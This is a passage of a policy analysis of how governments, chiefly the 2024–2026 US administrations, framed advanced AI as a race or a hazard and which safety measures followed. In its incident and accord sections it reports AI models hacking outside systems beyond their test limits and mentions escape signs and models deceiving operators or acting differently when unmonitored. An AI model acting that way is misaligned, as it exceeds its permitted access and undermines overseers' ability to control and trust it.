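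Five months later the USCC called for its crash programme. The timing suggests that the essay had some influence, but an expert on AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged what was already common wisdom inside the laboratories. If so, officials might well have heard the same argument from somebody else. The essay also had early critics. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind its forecast of AGI by 2027. *Against Aschenbrenner*, published that July, argued that the essay made the dangerous contest between nations it described more likely.

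Open letters have had less effect than their lists of signatories might suggest. The 2015 letter reached the Pentagon's research office, but JASON dismissed it. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 people working at leading AI companies signed another. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Trump responded that September that there would be no brakes.

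### Did interested parties manufacture the concern?

Some of Trump's allies think the alarm was organised. Basu reports that when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly about the dangers of AI in September 2026, the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast run by technology investors including Sacks, presented the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

This charge is based on real conflicts of interest. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that its model is uniquely powerful, and it has given money to a political group that backs candidates who favour tighter rules. Gladstone sells AI training for officials, and its report recommended that the government spend heavily on such training. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and the report's third author, left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report became public.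 Aschenbrenner opened a hedge fund around the time his essay came out. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had bet on companies that would profit if he was right.

The people making the charge also have interests, so any argument that money discredits one side applies to both. Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host. He has also endorsed an election campaign worth over $100 million to support Trump's AI policy and punish candidates who want tougher rules.

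Some of the persuaders also proposed measures that would hurt their own industry. The Harris brothers had run an AI company and expected many in the industry to find their recommendations overzealous. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic and a friend of Aschenbrenner, defended Aschenbrenner's fund as a case of him backing his stated views with his own money, and a spokesperson said he had almost all his net worth in it. That is decent evidence that he believes AI will grow quickly, but it isn't evidence about whether racing China is wise, since the fund could profit from a race that ended badly for everyone else.

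The timing of official concern is the best evidence that campaigners could not create it at will. Despite the famous signatories of 2015, officials mostly waited until models could write, program and hack. Interests probably had more influence over how officials understood the problem. A government that hears mainly from investors will think of AGI as a race, while one that hears mainly from safety researchers will think of it as a matter of control. In September 2026 Basu reported that people inside AI companies feared this division would harden and warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump.

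### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that AI models, one of them Chinese, had acted on real systems outside the limits of their tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that specialists already knew such behaviour was possible in theory.

Officials reacted within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. On 3 August, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing. A group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, which suggests the worry extended beyond Trump's opponents. Campaign groups wrote to the White House and Congress asking for a federal investigation.

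These were requests for information and did not restrict what companies could do. That was a reasonable first step, because it was still unclear how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from badly specified test instructions. But the survey's respondents, who answered before the disclosures, also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of loss of control. The officials who wrote to OpenAI in August seem to have been improvising.

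Incidents cannot explain most of the earlier steps, because the British strategy of 2021, the USCC's recommendation, MI5's speech and Congress's order to the Pentagon all preceded the summer's disclosures. Incidents may have mattered more that autumn. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September is partly for reporting incidents, and the Qiushi essay of November described signs of escape as having already appeared. Both came after the disclosures, but neither government has said publicly how much the summer's events influenced it.

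The table compares the four explanations with the main turning points. "Strong" means the timing fits and an official, or someone close to the events, gave that reason. "Some" means the timing fits but the other evidence is thin.

| Turning point | Capability | Rivalry | People | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Strong (AlphaGo) | Strong (fear of Western superiority) | Little evidence | None |
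| British warning about AGI, September 2021 | Weak | Weak | Unknown | None |
| State Department's request for a report, October 2022 | Weak | Weak | Strong (Gladstone's briefings) | None |
| New policies in all three countries, 2023 | Strong (ChatGPT and GPT-4) | Some, mainly in China and the US | Some | None |
| USCC's call for a crash programme, November 2024 | Some | Strong | Some (*Situational Awareness*) | None |
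| Congress's order to the Pentagon, December 2025 | Some | Some (DeepSeek) | Unknown | None |
| White House alarm, April to June 2026 | Strong (Mythos) | Mixed: a reason to act, then a reason to do less | Strong, mostly against new rules | Some |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Some | Weak | Little evidence | Some |
| Burnham's statement, November 2026 | Strong (automated AI research) | Weak | Strong (the institute's directors) | Some |
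| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Some | Some | Little evidence | Some |

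## How these views shape AI safety policy

Two officials can be equally worried about AI and want very different policies. If framing steers policy, officials should favor speed when they describe AI as a race and testing when they describe it as a hazard. The United States is a good place to check this, because two presidents who described AI differently oversaw nine AI measures in just under two years.

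### What each view favours

| View of advanced AI | Main fear | Measures that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is irrelevant for now | Existing systems fail in use | Reliability engineering for each system |
| AI is a race | A rival gets ahead | Speed, fewer rules, secrecy about the best models |
| AI is a hazard | The technology does harm whoever owns it | Tests by people independent of the developer |
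| The state depends on private laboratories | Companies withhold, alter or leak what the state needs | Vetting of models, and contract terms on their use |

JASON took the first view in 2017 and recommended turning AI into a proper engineering discipline. The USCC took the second when it proposed a crash programme, and Britain's testing institute comes closest to the third. The fourth view is newer. In the 2000s, DARPA paid for the research it wanted, but by 2026 private companies owned the most capable models and could refuse to sell them on the government's terms.

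Officials with different views can support the same measure. Those who fear accidents and those who fear Chinese spies will both want to know whether a model can hack. The motive for testing is clearer from what the testers look for, who sees the results and what happens if a model does badly.

### The nine measures

| Date | Measure | Who has to act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | Federal agencies | Faster adoption, limits on use, voluntary tests of frontier models |
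| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Senior officials | Withdrawal of Biden-era restrictions, and an action plan |
| June 2025 | New name and remit for the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department | Tests for security dangers, by agreement with developers |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Federal agencies | Fewer rules, more infrastructure, promotion of American AI abroad |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Security agencies, with developers free to volunteer | A secret threshold for hacking skills, and early government access to models above it |
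| 5 June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Defence and intelligence agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Faster adoption, several suppliers, no outside control of systems in use |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control directive | Anthropic | No access to two models for any foreign national |
| 29 September 2026 | Order on "super intelligence" | Federal agencies | A change of vocabulary |
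| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, by their own promise | Four layers of controls and audits |

Only the 12 June directive legally forced an AI company to change what it was doing. The rest gave instructions to officials, set terms for companies that wanted government business, or relied on companies to volunteer.

### From Biden's memorandum to the Action Plan

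President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) combined the race and hazard views. It told agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American AI secrets from foreign spies. It also gave the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A companion framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing people from the president's decisions about nuclear weapons.

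Three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Klare describes it as directing senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. But some of Biden's policy lasted much longer, since Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. As in Britain, the new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre kept testing models by agreement with their developers. Its new remit emphasised hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and now included assessing foreign AI systems. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials evaluate their new models through the centre before release, according to the Washington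 Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the clearest statement of the race view. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and Klare quotes its claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the plan, the administration blamed unnecessary regulation for holding companies back. But it also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and called for research into how models work and how to control them.

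### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until recently, Anthropic was the only AI company approved for classified military work, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). The Pentagon therefore depended heavily on Anthropic when the two negotiated a contract in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

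The Pentagon held that it alone could set the rules for the AI it buys. The democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that courts and Congress already decide what the armed forces may do. The practical argument is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not object halfway through an operation.

Anthropic's limits covered uses that the law might allow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Action Plan, told the writer Yascha Mounk in an interview that the government generally needs a warrant to collect private data about Americans directly, but can often acquire data in other ways. AI makes that gap more important for surveillance because a model can read and connect records that no agency has the staff to go through. A technical argument for the limit on weapons is that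 neural networks are unpredictable, which had worried JASON in 2017.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that American law provides for cases where an adversary might use a supplier to sabotage or spy on military systems. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* dates the designation to March and reports that it stopped Anthropic from doing business with the government and its contractors. However, Klare found that many federal agencies still used Claude in some way.

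Whether the label was justified depends on what counts as a risk. Nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of working for an enemy, and the government's continued use of its models suggests that officials did not consider them sabotaged. But a supplier that can restrict a weapon's use creates a kind of dependence, whatever its motives. As of September 2026 the dispute was in federal court, and Klare thought the two sides might still settle it amicably.

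### The June order: a voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking skills and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

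Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model "to other trusted partners". News reports often shortened this to 30 days before release, but the public might get the model much later than the partners. Developers may also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Under another provision, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

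The limits resulted from bargaining. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. David Sacks and a White House economic official then pushed for the language against licensing. A source told Axios that Sacks also won the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The window was 90 days in an earlier draft, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported.

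It is less clear how much else changed. An editor's note in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The two accounts may be compatible, because changing 90 to 30 barely alters the wording but cuts the time for testing by two-thirds.

Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. That seems to describe the direction correctly, but the order's review is narrow because the NSA's threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators would fall below the threshold, and developers would have no reason under the order to show it to anyone.

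### The June memorandum: terms for suppliers

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) followed on 5 June, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), though Klare gives 6 June. It replaced NSM-25 and dealt largely with the problem that the dispute with Anthropic had exposed.

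The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the memorandum's main terms. Agencies must bring in advanced models from several suppliers and make sure that nobody outside government can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system troops depend on. The memorandum also orders an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a reserve of outside experts, and it requires that systems in use be "robust, steerable, controllable".

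According to Breaking Defense (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. It also allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the NSA was already using. But the administration did not give the Pentagon everything it wanted. The Star noted that the memorandum does not order agencies to label such companies supply chain risks, or make them all adopt the "all lawful uses" standard.

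An army has good reason to refuse software that its maker can switch off during a battle. But the rule against outside changes also makes the maker wait for permission before fixing or disabling a model that it finds has begun to ignore instructions. An official worried mainly about unreliable suppliers would write the rule that way, while one worried about loss of control would want a quick exception for dangerous faults.

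Readers disagree about whether the memorandum was cautious. Klare treats it as part of a more careful approach and points to its demand for "rigorous" testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. They are comparing it with different earlier policies, since the memorandum demands more testing than Trump's policy of 2025 but puts more weight on speed than Biden's did. Critics also doubted its protections for civil liberties, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to them.

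### The directive against two models

The government went much further on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. It sent the company an export control directive covering Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

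The private letter came from the Commerce Department's export control office, apparently after the head of Amazon called officials about weaknesses in Fable. The government published no reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and objected that the method had uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that he could not tell how serious the problem was.

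A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for weak safeguards, since an American criminal could exploit them just as well. The likely reason for it is that the Commerce Department can restrict exports at short notice, and can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It had no comparable power to recall a model for being unsafe.

The government relented in stages. In a late June letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6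 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

McGuire concluded that the voluntary scheme of 2 June was in reality "kind of mandatory". The order's promise about licensing is consistent with this, because it covers only powers under that section and does not affect export law. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model must now consider what might happen if it refuses.

The directive was as binding as anything at step 4 of the priority scale. But it was not a measure against AGI, because officials seem to have feared that foreigners would get help with hacking, and a narrow hacking program could raise the same fear. In a survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The directive,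 issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because it came after release.

### The September accord

By September companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and the administration turned to promises. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

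1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. This commitment reflects the hazard view. The June order dealt with people who might use a model to hack, and the accord also covers models that hack without being told to.

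The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Basu adds that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are meant to address that problem, but under the accord the company appoints the people in both.

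### Securitisation

In international relations, securitisation theory describes what happens when governments call something a security threat. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed it in Copenhagen in the 1990s. Somebody with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist, such as acting in secret or bypassing the legislature. The theory concerns what the label permits, whether or not the threat is real. Wæver generally thought societies did better to handle problems through ordinary politics.

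The 12 June directive fits the theory well. Officials cited national security, gave no public explanation and took a product away from its users within hours, without a vote or a hearing. The "supply chain risk" label also fits, because it turned a disagreement over contract terms into a question of whether a supplier was dangerous.

Other events fit the theory less well. The order of 2 June responded to a similar threat with a voluntary scheme and a promise not to create licences. The strongest language also came late. According to Sobhan, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day the government lifted its restrictions. If language alone were enough to justify exceptional measures, that comparison should have come before a crackdown. The theory helps to explain how officials could act so fast on 12 June, but not why they chose to, or why they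 stopped 18 days later.

The theory also tends to assume that governments raise the alarm, but here AI companies did much of it. Anthropic had withheld its first Mythos model because of the danger, and Basu reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. It wanted Congress to pass a law giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair procedure. In the theory's terms, Anthropic accepted that the threat was real and asked for it to be handled through ordinary politics.

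### Does the security framing make AI safer?

Critics can object that the NSA's tests and threshold are classified, so outside researchers cannot check whether they measure the right things. McGuire thought publishing the standards would probably help, but said the government could manage without doing so because so few companies were involved. The unexplained directive did more damage, because other developers could not tell from it what to fix.

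The framing has also strained relations with allies. The directive did not distinguish between a British safety researcher and a Chinese spy. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and taken literally, the directive would have cut the institute off from the model. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them reach China. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. The Pentagon had wanted its contracts to protect it from a similar power over its own access.

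Evidence on cooperation with rivals is mixed. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation included Jacob Helberg, now an under secretary of state, who told reporters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Yet Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. China's draft export controls of October suggest that rivalry is spreading to the models themselves, but China had its own reasons for the controls and may not have been copying Washington.

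The best argument for the security framing is that it gives the government authority to act. The Commerce Department could stop the use of a powerful model in an evening, and it obtained lasting promises from the developer in return for lifting the ban. No American safety body had ever had such power. Using that power on the wrong targets is still a drawback, but officials now know they could act if a model began causing serious harm.

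Another advantage is skill, since the NSA employs hackers and knows about attacks that are still secret. It can judge a model's hacking ability better than most civilian testers. It also has good reason to keep some tests private, because publishing a test of how to attack a power grid would show people how to attack one. But skill in hacking gives an agency no obvious advantage in assessing some other dangers, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions.

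The claim that security brings money has less support in the United States than in Britain, where the latest Budget funded testing and cyber defence. Schneider joked that CAISI's budget was less than a New York basketball star earns in two weeks. The June order contains no new funds. It directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money to spare for AI that detects software flaws.

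### A race with checks

The Trump administration talked of an AI race but still adopted safety measures. It kept a testing centre, offered companies a review of their models, forced one company to withdraw two models and collected promises from six companies. The strong version of the claim that framing steers policy, in which talk of a race prevents safety measures, is therefore wrong.

Trump's officials seem to have taken on a new worry while still believing in the race with China. McGuire thought that Mythos had caused a "sea change" and that the policy of leaving companies alone had ended months before June, which could suggest that officials had stopped believing in the race. But in September Trump was still boasting of America's lead over China and, because of that lead, refusing to slow down.

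A US government that wants to stay ahead in AI has reason to find out what its best models can do, protect them from foreign spies and fix the software they could attack. It has less reason to delay American companies. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that developers should pause until someone knows how to keep AI reliably under human control, and calls fear of competition a "perennial objection" to American pauses. McGuire also thought time was short, but he wanted a large lead over China so that the United States would have time to write its rules carefully.

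There is direct evidence that the race affected the details of policy. Trump gave competitiveness as his reason for cancelling the stricter order, and the version he signed was voluntary. The industry leaders who made that argument to him also stood to gain from weaker rules, so it is hard to separate the idea's influence from theirs. Still, the argument persuaded Trump, and an appeal to their companies' profits might not have.

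Framing also seems to have affected what officials looked for. The June order provides for testing models' hacking abilities, which a rival could exploit, and the June directive singled out foreigners. The Action Plan called for research into controlling models, and the June memorandum required controllable systems, but neither called for companies to keep their models from breaking into outside systems unprompted. The September accord did, after several companies had admitted to such incidents, but it was only a promise. A government concerned first with the danger from the models themselves would probably have asked the NSA, or a better-suited body, to find out whether a model still follows instructions when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.
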